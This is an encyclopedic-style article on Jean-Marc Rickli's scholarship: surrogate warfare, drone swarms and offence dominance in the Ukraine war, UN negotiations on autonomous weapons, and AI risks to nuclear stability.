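# Jean-Marc Rickli on AI, drone swarms and international security

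## Rickli's career and the theory of surrogate warfare

Jean-Marc Rickli is a Swiss scholar of international relations who studies how artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies change war. He works at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that educates leaders, hosts dialogue between governments and does research. Much of his writing concerns what happens when a state hands fighting over to someone or something else, and how much control the state keeps. A 2019 book set out the theory of this practice, known as surrogate warfare. Later texts, mostly co-written, deal with drones in the Ukraine war, the control of autonomous weapons, and the military uses of disinformation and brain technology.

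Rickli earned his doctorate in international relations at Oxford. He was an assistant professor at Khalifa University in Abu Dhabi and in the Department of Defence Studies of King's College London before moving to GCSP, where he is now Head of Global and Emerging Risks. According to GCSP's staff profile, *Dr Jean-Marc Rickli*, he also founded and directs its Polymath Initiative, which tries to bring scientists and policymakers together, and represents the centre in the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. The Swiss government supports GCSP, and 54 member states govern it. Its publications carry a notice that the views expressed belong to their authors.

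The term "emerging technology" has a fairly loose meaning in this work. *The War in Ukraine*, a 2024 study by Rickli and his GCSP colleague Mantellassi, uses it for technologies that are relatively new, grow fast, could be highly disruptive and are developing in uncertain directions. The term describes a stage of development, not a particular device. "Autonomous weapon" is narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. UN texts call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. A drone that a pilot steers by video link is not an autonomous weapon, however far away the pilot is.

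### What a patron hands over

Rickli wrote *Surrogate Warfare* (2019) with Andreas Krieg, a security scholar at King's College London who works on the Middle East. They define surrogate warfare as a patron's outsourcing of the burdens of war, in whole or in part, to human or technological substitutes to reduce its costs. The patron is the state or group that hands over the burden, and the surrogate is the person, group or machine that takes it on. The costs are lives, money and the political damage to leaders from losing lives or spending money.

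The book opens with examples more than three thousand years apart. At Kadesh, in a battle the book dates to 1294 BC, Hittite chariots surrounded the pharaoh Ramses II before two large parts of his army had arrived, and mercenaries from Canaan helped him hold out. In 1579 the English privateer Francis Drake, sailing under a royal licence to raid Spanish shipping, seized a treasure galleon off the Pacific coast of South America. He came home with spoils worth half the Crown's ordinary annual revenue, and Elizabeth I could still plausibly deny responsibility. In 2009 and 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm probably made by the United States and Israel, altered the rotor speeds of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant until they broke, and Iran had to replace more than a tenth of them. Ramses needed extra troops, Elizabeth needed a capability that she lacked and could deny using, and the makers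 of Stuxnet wanted to hit a guarded nuclear site without mobilising any forces.

Motives vary in the same way today. Some states lack the troops or the skills, some want deniability, and some want fighters whom the local population will accept. Krieg (2016), in *Surrogate War and the Illusion of State-Centrism*, a preview of the book, gave most weight to a mismatch between the pressure to act and the public's tolerance for casualties. Since the end of the Cold War, he argued, publics have feared diffuse risks more than a visible enemy. Governments feel pressure to address these risks, but voters, especially in the West, will not accept many deaths for a threat they cannot see. A surrogate lets a government act while keeping the war out of public view. In an October 2021 interview for Polytechnique Insights, *Is there anything new about 'surrogate' warfare?*, Krieg called the result "cabinet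 warfare", after the eighteenth-century princes who fought wars as they saw fit, with no parliament to check them.

Krieg and Rickli call the wider condition "neotrinitarian war", a play on the trinity of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war. Rickli's *Surrogate warfare and the transformation of war in the 2020s* (GCSP, 2021) describes that trinity as society, state and soldier, with the state sending citizens to fight for their society's security. Society therefore feels the losses and has a reason to ask what they are for. Using surrogates moves the heaviest losses outside the trinity. Krieg and Rickli tie the change to four features of present conflicts. They are globalised, since they cross borders and no single authority can contain them, and privatised, since non-state groups compete with states in the use of force. They are also "securitised", meaning that governments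 treat subjectively defined risks as threats, and "mediatised", meaning that any military mistake can reach an audience at home and abroad. The state becomes a remote manager of violence, and Wingo (2020), reviewing *Surrogate Warfare* for the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, included the implications of this among the broader ethical dilemmas the book addresses. Rickli's 2021 version extends the role of patron to non-state groups and even individuals.

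Krieg's main illustration was the war against Islamic State in Syria and Iraq. Iran backed militias, most prominently Hezbollah. Russia gave air cover to former special forces soldiers working as private contractors. The United States supported the mostly Kurdish People's Protection Units, which Turkey regards as an offshoot of the PKK, the Kurdish militant group it fights at home. All of them named Islamic State as the enemy while securing a position for after its fall. The surrogates clashed with one another, which Krieg thought had so far kept their patrons out of a major direct confrontation. Yet he also called those patrons "mere bystanders" and expected non-state groups to settle the future of both countries. If both judgements are right, surrogates let patrons stay involved at little risk of fighting each other directly, but are a poor way for them to get what they want.

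Proxy war in the Cold War sense is only one form of surrogate warfare. A proxy typically has its own quarrel with the patron's enemy, and the patron supports it. Krieg and Rickli also count hired auxiliaries, commercial companies and machines as surrogates, none of which needs a quarrel of its own. Surrogates may supplement the patron's army as well as replace it. Rickli bases the distinction on technology, which he says has become a surrogate "in its own right". This matters to the argument because outsourcing is not new, and Krieg and Rickli's own book includes an example from Kadesh. Their claim of a transformation therefore has to rest on the machines and on the looser tie between society and soldier.

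### Machines as surrogates

Drones, malware and bots qualify because the theory defines a surrogate only by its function, as anything that takes on the patron's political, operational or financial burden. A militia does this by risking its members, and an armed drone does it by keeping the pilot out of range. Stuxnet took the place of a military strike that would have needed forces and a public justification, and online trolls and bots can wear down an adversary's will without combat.

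The book has a chapter titled "Externalizing the Burden of War to the Machine". Williams (2020), reviewing *Surrogate Warfare* in *Ethics & International Affairs*, gives the fullest account of its argument about technology. Krieg and Rickli start with current drone operations and trace the spread of autonomy from surveillance towards, potentially, the strike itself. Williams finds their treatment of cyber operations as part of the same development most original. Drones, malware and AI form an "assemblage" that may come to operate too fast for meaningful human control. Much of the innovation also happens outside governments and armed forces, so arms control treaties and state control of research budgets have less influence over it.

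In 2021 Rickli cited the war over Nagorno-Karabakh as evidence. He wrote that in six weeks of fighting Azerbaijan, a small state with armed drones, Armenia lost 47% of its combat vehicles and 93% of its artillery. These figures are better evidence of what drones can destroy than of surrogacy, because Azerbaijan fought the war openly and under its own flag.

### Distance and control

The book's central trade-off is between deniability and control. Advisers in the field, regular orders and shared communications give a patron control over a surrogate, but they are also evidence of the connection, so a patron who wants to deny it has to limit them. Krieg and Rickli conclude that a patron who seeks distance inevitably gives up direct control. Williams describes a range of arrangements, from special forces who live with a militia and advise it, to training and equipment provided from afar, to funding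 alone. At the far end, the patron merely benefits from what a group was going to do anyway. Looser arrangements give the surrogate more room to follow its own agenda.

Rickli and Mantellassi apply the idea of surrogate warfare to the IT Army of Ukraine. In the first days of the Russian invasion of 2022, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, called on hackers, hobbyists and security professionals to attack Russian targets online. The tech entrepreneur Yegor Aushev had prompted him. The call led to a Telegram channel with up to 300,000 users, where organisers post targets. Far fewer people probably take part in the attacks, but the number is undisclosed. Members defaced the website of the energy company Gazprom and flooded Russian rail and flight booking services with traffic to knock them offline. Researchers at ETH Zurich found a diffuse organisation with a core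 team housed by the Ukrainian authorities. Other hacking groups are formally separate but keep in contact with it and seem to help.

Rickli and Mantellassi call this a "perfect example of surrogacy", whatever its practical effect. It fits the theory better on capacity than on distance. Ukraine gained capacity, but a minister who recruits in public gives up most of his deniability, so the desire for distance does not explain the loss of control here. The group's openness and size explain it better, because nobody can vet or supervise a crowd of that kind. The evidence of harm is also thin. On escalation, the study reports fears that Anonymous, a hacker collective that joined in early, might provoke Russia, but no case in which it did. The evidence of legal confusion is firmer. A civilian who disrupts Russian military communications from a third country might become a legitimate target there,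 and the International Committee of the Red Cross has issued eight rules for civilian hackers and four obligations for the states that should restrain them.

The same study describes a harsher case, in which Russia relied on the Wagner Group, a private military company, for most of its assault on the city of Bakhmut. The city fell in May 2023, and part of Wagner then mutinied against the Russian leadership.

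A militia can slip out of its patron's control because it has its own aims. A drone has none, so in that respect a patron should control it better than any human surrogate. Krieg took the opposite view in the 2021 interview, arguing that a patron always has some control over a surrogate, whereas AI takes over the decision itself and leaves the human unable to control it. That is too strong as a general rule, because whoever launches an autonomous weapon can still choose the time, the area and the kinds of target. But the patron gives up the chance to correct a mistake after launch, and the weapon may behave unpredictably in conditions that its makers never tested.

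Malware gives some idea of how this works. Stuxnet ran without any link to its makers, who had tailored it to the industrial controllers it was meant to corrupt, and Krieg and Rickli judge that it achieved its objective. NotPetya, which Rickli and Mantellassi attribute to the Kremlin-backed group Sandworm, originally targeted Ukraine in 2017 but shut down computers across the globe and did more than $10 billion of damage. Neither worm had an operator steering it, so distance alone cannot explain the difference. Control over a machine seems to depend more on how narrowly its makers design it, how well they test it and whether anyone can stop it.

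The reasons for giving up control also differ. Ukrainian forces reportedly let the Saker Scout drone attack on its own when jamming had cut off the operator, which has nothing to do with deniability. A drone also offers less deniability than a militia, because a government can hardly claim that its own drone acted independently. It can still blame a malfunction or deny that the drone belonged to it.

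### The reviews and the war in Ukraine

Williams found the case for a transformation of war compelling but thought the chapter on ethics was probably the weakest in the book. That chapter applies the traditional tests of a just war and notes, for example, that "last resort" loses force when fighting puts little burden on the patron. Williams objected that it does not consider whether surrogate warfare might change the tests themselves. He also criticized the book's treatment of regulation. Krieg and Rickli argue that the usual state controls work badly because private firms drive the technology, but they do not consider bringing software engineers under the law of armed conflict, or changing the culture of technology firms as a softer form of restraint. They do mention that Google withdrew from Project Maven, a US military AI project, in large part because its staff objected.

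The complaint is fair, because the paper's own diagnosis points to the firms. It is less clear how much either remedy would achieve. Liability would require a court to trace an unlawful strike to one engineer's choice among the work of many. Company culture can also have the opposite effect, as when the data firm Palantir reportedly offered Ukraine its targeting products for free early in the war.

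Wingo recommended the book to US officers but objected to its scope. The book ends with a long case study of Iran, which the authors regard as the most effective user of surrogates, but it examines no power that could match the United States.

Other scholars worry about the vocabulary. Rauta, Ayton and colleagues (2019), in *A Symposium*, debated "surrogate warfare" in the journal *Defence Studies*, with Krieg and Rickli among the contributors. Biegon, Rauta and Watts (2021), in *Remote Warfare*, list it with other recent labels, including "hybrid", "vicarious" and "grey zone" war. They focus on "remote warfare", a term they think writers have applied to ever more actors and practices without saying what it excludes. They ask what properties connect autonomous weapons with military aid to partners who do the fighting. The same question applies to "surrogate warfare", and it is harder to answer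 because Krieg's 2016 preview counts manned air power as a surrogate. If that includes a state's own pilots, the infantry are almost the only forces that fight directly.

The concept works as an explanation of why governments use surrogates. Militias, contractors and drones can all spare a government casualties and scrutiny, and researchers can test whether governments with such means use force more readily. The concept explains much less about what happens once surrogates are used, since a militia with its own ambitions and a missile with faulty software fail for unrelated reasons and need different remedies.

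The war in Ukraine posed a larger difficulty for the theory. In their 2024 study, Rickli and Mantellassi cite *Surrogate Warfare* for the expectation that confrontation in this century would largely stay below the threshold of open war and often be conducted through surrogates. They say such analyses reflected a world that expected war to become small, remote and less deadly. Rickli had written in May 2021 that the Clausewitzian way of war would not disappear, although the great-power tension he had in mind was between the United States and China. Krieg was less cautious that October, when he said that decision makers in Russia, among other countries, did not want to launch major combat operations. Four months later Russia sent 200,000 troops into Ukraine. Both sides have since used surrogates alongside mass armies, and by June 2022 Ukraine was losing about 200 of its own soldiers a day.

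## Drone swarms and the advantage of attack, tested against the war in Ukraine

Rickli's second major claim about machines in war is that they can give the attacker an advantage, and drone swarms are his main example. A drone swarm is a group of drones that share a goal and communicate to adjust their behaviour. If a missile brings one down, another can take over its target. A hundred drones launched together on routes fixed before take-off are not a swarm, because none reacts to what happens to the others.

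Rickli took up the subject in 2018, first in a January paper for GCSP on autonomous weapons and strategic stability, then in a July article for the magazine *UN Special*, *The Impact of Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability*. He and his GCSP colleague Gëzim Vllasi returned to it in *The Weaponization of Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on Global Risk* (2025), which cites the January paper. They argue that a swarm can overwhelm traditional defences by coordinating many simultaneous attacks, and add that even non-state groups can get the technology at fairly low cost.

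### Saturation and the incentive to strike first

An air defence has a limited number of missiles ready to fire and limited time to fire them. As a hypothetical example, suppose a defence can attempt 30 interceptions during a raid, each with a 90% chance of success. If 20 drones attack and it makes one attempt at each, it destroys 18 on average and 2 get through. If 50 attack, its 30 attempts destroy 27 on average and 23 get through. The raid is two and a half times as large, but more than eleven times as many drones get through. Each drone beyond the first 30 adds one to the number that get through, compared with an average of a tenth for each drone up to that limit.

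The drones in this example do not need to communicate. An attacker can saturate a defence through numbers and timing alone, without a true swarm. But without communication, all 23 surviving drones might dive on the same fuel tank, whereas a swarm could share out the targets. A swarm could also operate without a pilot for each drone.

If drones are cheap and interceptors are expensive, attacking can become easier or cheaper than defending, a condition called offence dominance. On this argument, offence dominance weakens strategic stability, in which rival powers have little incentive to strike first or to race for arms. If two rivals both keep their bombers on open airfields within reach of the other's drones, whichever side waits in a crisis may lose its bombers, so both have a reason to strike first even if neither wants a war. In peacetime, if a hundred more attack drones cost less than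 the means of stopping them, both will buy attack drones, and each will see the other's purchases as a threat.

Others shared Rickli's worry. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, drew on Cold War lessons and complained that the effect of such weapons on peace and stability had received little systematic attention. Johnson (2020), in *AI, Drone Swarming, and Escalation Risks in Future Warfare*, warned of "use-them-or-lose-them" situations between nuclear-armed powers.

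However, offence dominance creates a strong incentive to strike first only if the first strike can disarm the enemy, which means drones must reach its weapons before it uses them. If 23 drones reach a power station, they do great harm but leave the victim able to retaliate, so the attacker gains little by going first.

Drones could also make attack more tempting even if they don't overcome any defences. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) argue that when autonomous weapons replace soldiers, fewer of the attacker's soldiers die in an offensive war, which makes the war less politically damaging. They expect powers of similar strength to fight more "low intensity" conflicts, any of which might grow into a larger war. This argument is close to Rickli's theory of surrogates.

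*Swords and Shields*, an article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Affairs*, argues instead that low prices help the defender. Defensive weapons do not have to travel, and their makers can design them for ground the defender already knows. They should therefore be cheaper than offensive ones, and the defending state could afford more of them. In theory, low prices could favour either side, and the war in Ukraine is the largest test so far.

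### What the 2024 study found

Rickli and Mantellassi published their case study of the war in Ukraine in April 2024. It covers the fighting from the invasion of February 2022 to March 2024 and draws on open sources, mostly press reports, field reports by research institutes and official statements. They warn against generalising from a single war that is still going on. Many of the claims they had to work with also came from people with a commercial interest. The head of Palantir, for example, said his company was responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine, which they note is difficult to verify.

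Rickli and Mantellassi sort expert opinion on military AI into three camps, following their earlier chapter, *Artificial Intelligence in Warfare*. Enthusiasts expect AI to transform how wars are fought, and perhaps in time the nature of war. Pragmatists expect a more limited change. Deniers think that the technology is too immature and unreliable for combat, and that armed forces are too slow to adopt it. The conclusions of the 2024 study put them among the pragmatists.

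The same chapter divides the military uses of AI into three roles. As an analytical enabler, AI collects and combines data so that commanders can decide faster. The Ukrainian application GIS Arta takes in data from drones, smartphones and rangefinders and sends the order to fire to the closest suitable gun. This reportedly cut the time between finding a target and firing on it almost tenfold, and let Ukraine rely on fewer guns that moved more often. Software from the US company Primer translated intercepted Russian communications and picked out the useful parts. However, people uploaded much of the network's data by hand, and headquarters and front-line units often had different pictures of the same battle.

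AI acts as a force multiplier when it gives weapons more autonomy, and as a disruptor when it produces and spreads false text, images and video. The faked speeches of the Ukrainian and Russian presidents were an example of disruption, but they had little effect on the fighting. Rickli and Mantellassi found all three roles in Ukraine but judged AI's overall effect on the battlefield to be limited so far. Russia's much-advertised battlefield AI was largely missing.

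Drones mattered far more, above all for finding targets. According to research published in October 2023, drone reconnaissance supplied 86% of the targets that Ukrainian forces identified. A report on the first months of the war, up to July 2022, found that Ukraine lost about 90% of the drones it used, and that the average drone lasted three to six flights depending on the model. A report from May 2023 put Ukrainian losses at up to 10,000 drones a month.

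Whether a military can sustain a 90% loss rate depends on how easily it can replace the drones. The Turkish TB2, which had destroyed Russian vehicles and air defences in the first weeks of the war, cost $2 million to $10 million, and Ukraine could not keep losing it at that rate. Small commercial drones were cheap enough to replace. Ukraine had seven drone makers before the war and up to 200 by early 2024, and it planned to build a million first-person-view (FPV) drones that year. A pilot steers an FPV drone through its onboard camera, usually straight into the target, so its loss is expected.

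A report from February 2024 put the success rate of FPV flights at between 10% and 80%, depending on the pilot. A unit that needs five drones to score four hits at the higher rate would need forty at the lower one. A poor pilot can therefore cancel most of the saving from a cheap drone, which cost comparisons overlook when they count only the drone's price.

Rickli and Mantellassi also attribute much of the early success to Russian mistakes. The TB2 did well against armoured columns that had outrun their supplies and lacked infantry, air cover and effective air defence. Once Russia shortened its supply lines and organised its defences in the spring of 2022, it achieved much less. Ukraine's lead in FPV drones did not last either. In September 2023 Ukraine carried out about 400 FPV strikes and Russia about 200, but by early 2024 each side was carrying out roughly 1,000 a month.

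### Jamming and autonomy

Jamming gave the strongest push towards autonomy, though both armies also wanted to find and hit targets faster. An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one that carries the picture to the pilot and one that carries the commands back. A jammer disrupts these links with radio noise, and the pilot loses control of the drone, often just before it reaches the target. If software on board can recognise the target and complete the attack, the drone can still hit it after the links are lost.

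The Saker Scout, the Ukrainian drone that reportedly attacked without an operator under jamming, can identify 64 types of Russian military object. Russia's Lancet is a drone that circles until it finds something to dive on, and a new version can reportedly find and attack targets by itself. Rickli and Mantellassi are cautious about such reports because outsiders can hardly establish how much of an attack the software carried out. They cite an earlier UN report that a Turkish Kargu-2 drone had hunted fighters autonomously in Libya, which others disputed.

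They conclude more broadly that in an intense war, the immediate pressure to keep weapons working is stronger than the ethical and legal pressure to limit autonomy. This conclusion does not depend on any one report, and the war supports it at least as far as intentions go. Ukraine's minister for digital transformation called autonomous drones logical and inevitable, and both armies claimed to be fielding them.

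The new Lancet could reportedly also fly in swarms, but Rickli and Mantellassi concluded that "true" swarming "remains elusive for now". They thought the individual elements were emerging and expected jamming to speed up their combination. That effect of jamming is doubtful, because autonomy lets a single drone operate without its radio link, but a swarm needs links between its members, which an enemy can also jam. For some time, heavy jamming might instead lead to many drones that attack alone.

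Each improvement in jamming also forces the other side to fit better electronics, and Rickli and Mantellassi expect this to make drones more expensive. This weakens the argument for offence dominance, because saturation is worthwhile only as long as the attacker can afford to lose most of the drones it sends.

### Taking ground and striking from afar

The evidence in the 2024 study suggests that offence does not dominate on the ground. Troops and vehicles must gather before a large attack, and with drones always overhead, the defender sees them and directs artillery onto them. Rickli and Mantellassi found that drones had made it harder to concentrate forces, achieve surprise and conduct offensive operations, and had helped to freeze the front. Defenders in trenches are also easier to hit than before, but they do not have to cross open ground.

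Ukraine's offensive of summer 2023 shows the effect, though drones were only one of its causes. Russia had built a defensive line about 130 kilometres long, with trenches, vehicle traps and minefields. In the first two weeks, Ukraine lost up to 20% of the equipment it committed. It then gave up large armoured assaults and sent small groups of infantry forward instead. Dense minefields caused much of the damage, and Russian helicopters destroyed armoured vehicles from up to five kilometres away. Many of the Ukrainian soldiers had trained for only five weeks, and their commanders had spread them over three lines of advance.

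Attacks could still succeed, though drones seem to have made advancing harder. In September 2022 Ukraine surprised a thinly held Russian front near Kharkiv and retook about 6,000 square kilometres. Early in 2024 Russia captured the city of Avdiivka from defenders so short of shells that they let small groups of soldiers pass and fired only at larger ones.

Long-range strikes look different because the attacker does not have to hold anything afterwards and can choose among hundreds of substations, depots and factories, while the defender has to protect all of them. From autumn 2022 Russia attacked Ukraine's energy system with missiles and Iranian-designed Shahed 136 drones. Rickli and Mantellassi describe a clear desire to use the Shahed en masse to saturate defences. This is the same kind of saturation as in the invented example, and it did not require a swarm.

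The Black Sea campaign is the strongest evidence that attack has the advantage. Ukraine had no working navy, so it built explosive boats from commercial parts, apparently including a jet-ski engine and a Starlink satellite antenna. These boats and Ukraine's missiles, which cost less than the ships they hit, reportedly destroyed 40% of the tonnage of Russia's Black Sea fleet, and Russia moved part of the fleet away. Yet Ukraine used these weapons largely defensively, to keep its own shipping lanes open, and it kept Russia out of those waters without gaining Crimea.

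Attackers therefore seem to have the advantage in strikes from a distance but not in conquering territory. This advantage is narrower than the shift in the balance of attack and defence that Rickli and Vllasi describe, and it has different implications for strategic stability. A government that wants its neighbour's land has less reason to expect a quick victory, but one that wants to cripple its neighbour's ships in port has more reason to expect one and still has an incentive to strike first.

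The war in Ukraine gives less support to the idea that machines will let armies attack with little loss of life. Rickli and Mantellassi cite casualty rates of up to 900 a day and find that both armies are struggling to recruit and train enough soldiers.

### Whether drones decide wars

In their 2024 study, Rickli and Mantellassi describe drones as a key weapon of modern battlefields that cannot decide the outcome alone. They point out that artillery caused over 70% of casualties, and that Ukraine needed shells, armoured vehicles and trained people at least as badly as drones. They place themselves between two groups of scholars. Calcara and colleagues argued in the journal *International Security* in 2022 that drones had not revolutionised war, because they work only with skilled operators and alongside other weapons. Borsari and Davis, of the Center for European Policy Analysis, observed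 in 2023 that drones cannot seize and hold terrain. Dominika Kunertova, also writing in 2023, did see a revolution, but attributed it to large numbers of small, cheap, low-flying drones rather than the sophisticated aircraft that scholars had expected.

Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a revolution. Drones do not win wars alone, but neither do tanks or artillery, so this is weak evidence of how important drones are. If drones find most of the targets, they are also partly responsible for many of the casualties attributed to artillery. The 86% and 70% figures belong to the same chain of events, and they don't show how many of those shells would have hit anything without a drone to guide them.

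Rickli was bolder in 2025, a year later, when he and Vllasi wrote that massed drones in Ukraine and the Middle East had shown they could outmanoeuvre traditional defence systems, and called this "a new paradigm in warfare". The two texts are compatible if the new paradigm concerns air defence and the earlier caution concerns the outcome of wars. But the 2025 article does not make that distinction, so anyone who reads it alone will get a stronger impression of what drones have achieved than the evidence from Ukraine supports.

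### Swarms and defences since 2024

Even in the bolder article, Rickli and Vllasi wrote that these massed drones were not yet true swarms. They described the drones as increasingly autonomous, which fits with autonomy spreading gradually from one function to the next. Military expectations go much further. In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) describes visions in which swarms form the leading edge of the battlefront and make earlier methods of war obsolete. He also describes widespread doubt that anyone can use such weapons lawfully.

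The balance between drones and air defence now depends heavily on the price of interception. In the invented example, a defence that could afford 60 interceptions rather than 30 would let through about 5 of the 50 drones, down from 23. A cheap interceptor would undo much of the advantage of saturation, which is consistent with the reasoning in *Swords and Shields*. Rickli and Vllasi urge NATO to invest in weapons against swarms and in AI-driven defences that can operate independently. If both sides automate, the race that Rickli feared would extend to defence.

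Two years after the Ukraine study, at least one specialist still gave the advantage to the attacker. The Swiss press published an interview with him in August 2026, after an explosive drone was discovered in Leipzig. Swissinfo's *"Easier to attack than defend" against drones* (2026) called him a Swiss expert, and laRegione's *La sfida dei droni, attaccare è più facile che difendersi* (2026) named him as Roland Siegwart of ETH Zurich. He was discussing how to protect infrastructure, which is where defence is hardest. A cheaper interceptor lowers the cost of each shot, but a country with a thousand sites to protect still needs interceptors within reach of every one.

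## Human control of autonomous and nuclear weapons, and the talks in Geneva

If armies automate both attack and defence, people may no longer have time to check what their weapons are about to do. Governments have discussed this problem in Geneva since 2014, and Rickli represents GCSP in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the UN body on autonomous weapons. Only states take decisions in the GGE, but organisations such as GCSP can supply evidence and arguments. Rickli also co-chairs the working group on emerging security challenges of the Partnership for Peace Consortium, a network of defence academies and research institutes in NATO and partner countries.

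### How the GGE works

The GGE is part of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states. The treaty is a framework whose rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. A ban on autonomous weapons could become another protocol. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the members set up the GGE in 2016 and opened it to all of them. The group drafts text and recommendations but cannot make law, and the members decide at their own conferences what to do with its work.

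Decisions at the talks need consensus, so any country can block an agreement, as ABC News noted in *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This favours the states that want the fewest limits, because a country that plans to build autonomous weapons loses nothing if the talks collapse, and those that want a ban have to keep offering concessions to prevent that. Russia and the United States both develop such weapons and have resisted binding rules. The consensus rule does have a purpose, because a ban will not restrain the countries that have these weapons unless they accept it.

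In 2023 the members asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). An "instrument" could be a treaty or only a political declaration, so states that opposed one could help draft the elements without agreeing to a treaty.

### The 2024 submission on human control

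The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP) set out its position on 24 May 2024 in its *Submission on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*. The GCSP lists Rickli as one of four contributors, alongside Federico Mantellassi, Simon Cleobury and Nicolò Borgesano, so the arguments are the institution's and not his alone.

In 2014 highly autonomous weapons were a fairly distant prospect, which left time for slow diplomacy. In its submission, GCSP argued that by 2024 the technology for a fully autonomous weapon already existed. It thought it unlikely that anyone had yet used a weapon fully autonomously, a more cautious view than that in some press reports from Ukraine. It also said that partly autonomous weapons were already on the battlefield and raised many of the same concerns, whatever definition diplomats might settle on.

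The rest of the argument is about the people who operate these weapons. Armed forces want autonomy largely because they want to decide faster than the enemy. If one side speeds up, the other has to follow, and both have less time to understand what they are attacking. People also tend to trust machines too much and to leave hard choices to them. GCSP cites the political theorist Elke Schwarz, who argues that stress, heavy workloads, short deadlines and highly autonomous machines make this worse. An operator may end up approving every attack without being able to judge it, which GCSP calls "nominal human control". Full human control means that a person can understand, direct and stop a weapon's use of force.

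During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and little information beyond that classification. They fired, killing both British airmen. The Patriot was not acting as an autonomous weapon, because people approved the launch, but their approval provided almost no independent check on the system's classification.

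GCSP's example is Israel's use in Gaza of Lavender and Gospel, two AI systems that propose targets but do not fire weapons. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* quoted an Israeli officer who said he spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked. The Israeli army disputed this account of how the system was used. If the officer was right, a ban on weapons that fire without approval would not have affected these strikes, because he approved each one.

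The argument from speed is weaker when nobody is under immediate attack. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop a missile, but an army that plans to bomb a house often has hours. If its officers spend 20 seconds on the decision, it is because their commanders chose that pace, and a rule could require a slower one.

GCSP asks states to define the procedures and technical requirements that would make control effective, and to specify the resulting limits on design and use. It does not propose a standard of its own, so its submission leaves open whether 20 seconds is enough.

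### What to ban, and where to negotiate

GCSP backs the "two-tier approach", under which states would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and regulate the rest. GCSP saw agreement on this in the GGE and thought that at least the ban could become binding fairly soon. States find the ban easy to accept partly because it adds little to the law of war, which already forbids attacks with a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians.

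The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants rules that go beyond existing law. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because the ICRC sees a significant risk that they would attack civilians, the wounded or soldiers who are surrendering. It also proposes limiting other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus, which, unlike a tank, is a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers. An autonomous weapon might hit the bus after it has gone back to carrying civilians.

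Some governments argue that autonomy can make war more lawful. The United States told the GGE in 2018 that a machine does not fear for its life, so it can wait for better information where a frightened soldier might shoot, and that a more precise weapon can carry a smaller warhead. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages and could significantly reduce harm, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing reason for new restrictions.

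The claim may well be true of a particular weapon in conditions its makers have tested it for. That is a reason to allow weapons that pass such tests, as the two-tier approach would, but it does not justify using a weapon whose effects nobody can predict.

The Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the GGE the most realistic forum for negotiations. It advised against a parallel process while the GGE was still working, because such a process was unlikely to produce a ban that all the major states would ratify. If the GGE failed, the Centre expected a large majority of states to support negotiations in the UN General Assembly. It suggested that, in the meantime, the Assembly's disarmament committee could hold an annual session on the military use of AI.

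The argument for going to the Assembly immediately is that it decides by vote. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, and within a week the Assembly adopted the same text by 154 votes to 3. States can also negotiate outside the UN framework. After the CCW restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, a group of governments negotiated a separate ban and signed it in 1997. Supporters of this route argue that a treaty can make a weapon disreputable even among states that do not join it.

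The mine ban also supports GCSP's caution. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because they feared a Russian attack. A country that gives up autonomous weapons while a hostile neighbour keeps them may likewise regret it.

### AI and nuclear weapons

The CCW covers only conventional weapons, so even a treaty agreed there would not cover nuclear command and control, the people, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack and order the use of nuclear weapons. Rickli wrote about this in a chapter for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, a 2019 volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

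Nuclear deterrence relies on second-strike forces, the weapons that would survive a first attack and could be fired in return. States hide many of them in submarines or on launchers that move by road. Rickli argued that AI could put these forces at risk. A program that combines satellite images, radar and underwater sensors might pick out patterns that human analysts miss, and an enemy who knew where every weapon was could try to destroy them all. A state that feared this would have a reason to fire early in a crisis.

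Sceptics doubt that AI can soon find hidden forces reliably enough, and a simple calculation supports them for large arsenals. If an attacker had a 90% chance of locating each launcher, independently of the others, it would find all of them about 35% of the time if there were ten, but only about 0.5% of the time if there were fifty. It would also need to hit them before they moved, and one surviving launcher could destroy a city.

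In their RAND study *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, Geist and Lohn (2018) found experts divided on this point. AI has improved a great deal since then, but no program can find a submarine that leaves no trace in sensor data. Geist and Lohn also concluded that beliefs about AI may matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government that wrongly thinks its submarines are exposed may let commanders launch sooner. The sceptics' technical case is strong, but it reduces the danger only if nervous governments accept it.

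Rickli's other concern was inadvertent escalation, in which a state makes a conflict worse without meaning to. For example, an algorithm might misread a military exercise as preparation for an attack. Even a very accurate system would produce false alarms. A warning program that checked its data once a minute and was wrong once in a million checks would raise a false alarm about every two years, or more than fifty in a century. If a real attack came at most once in that century, almost every alarm would be false.

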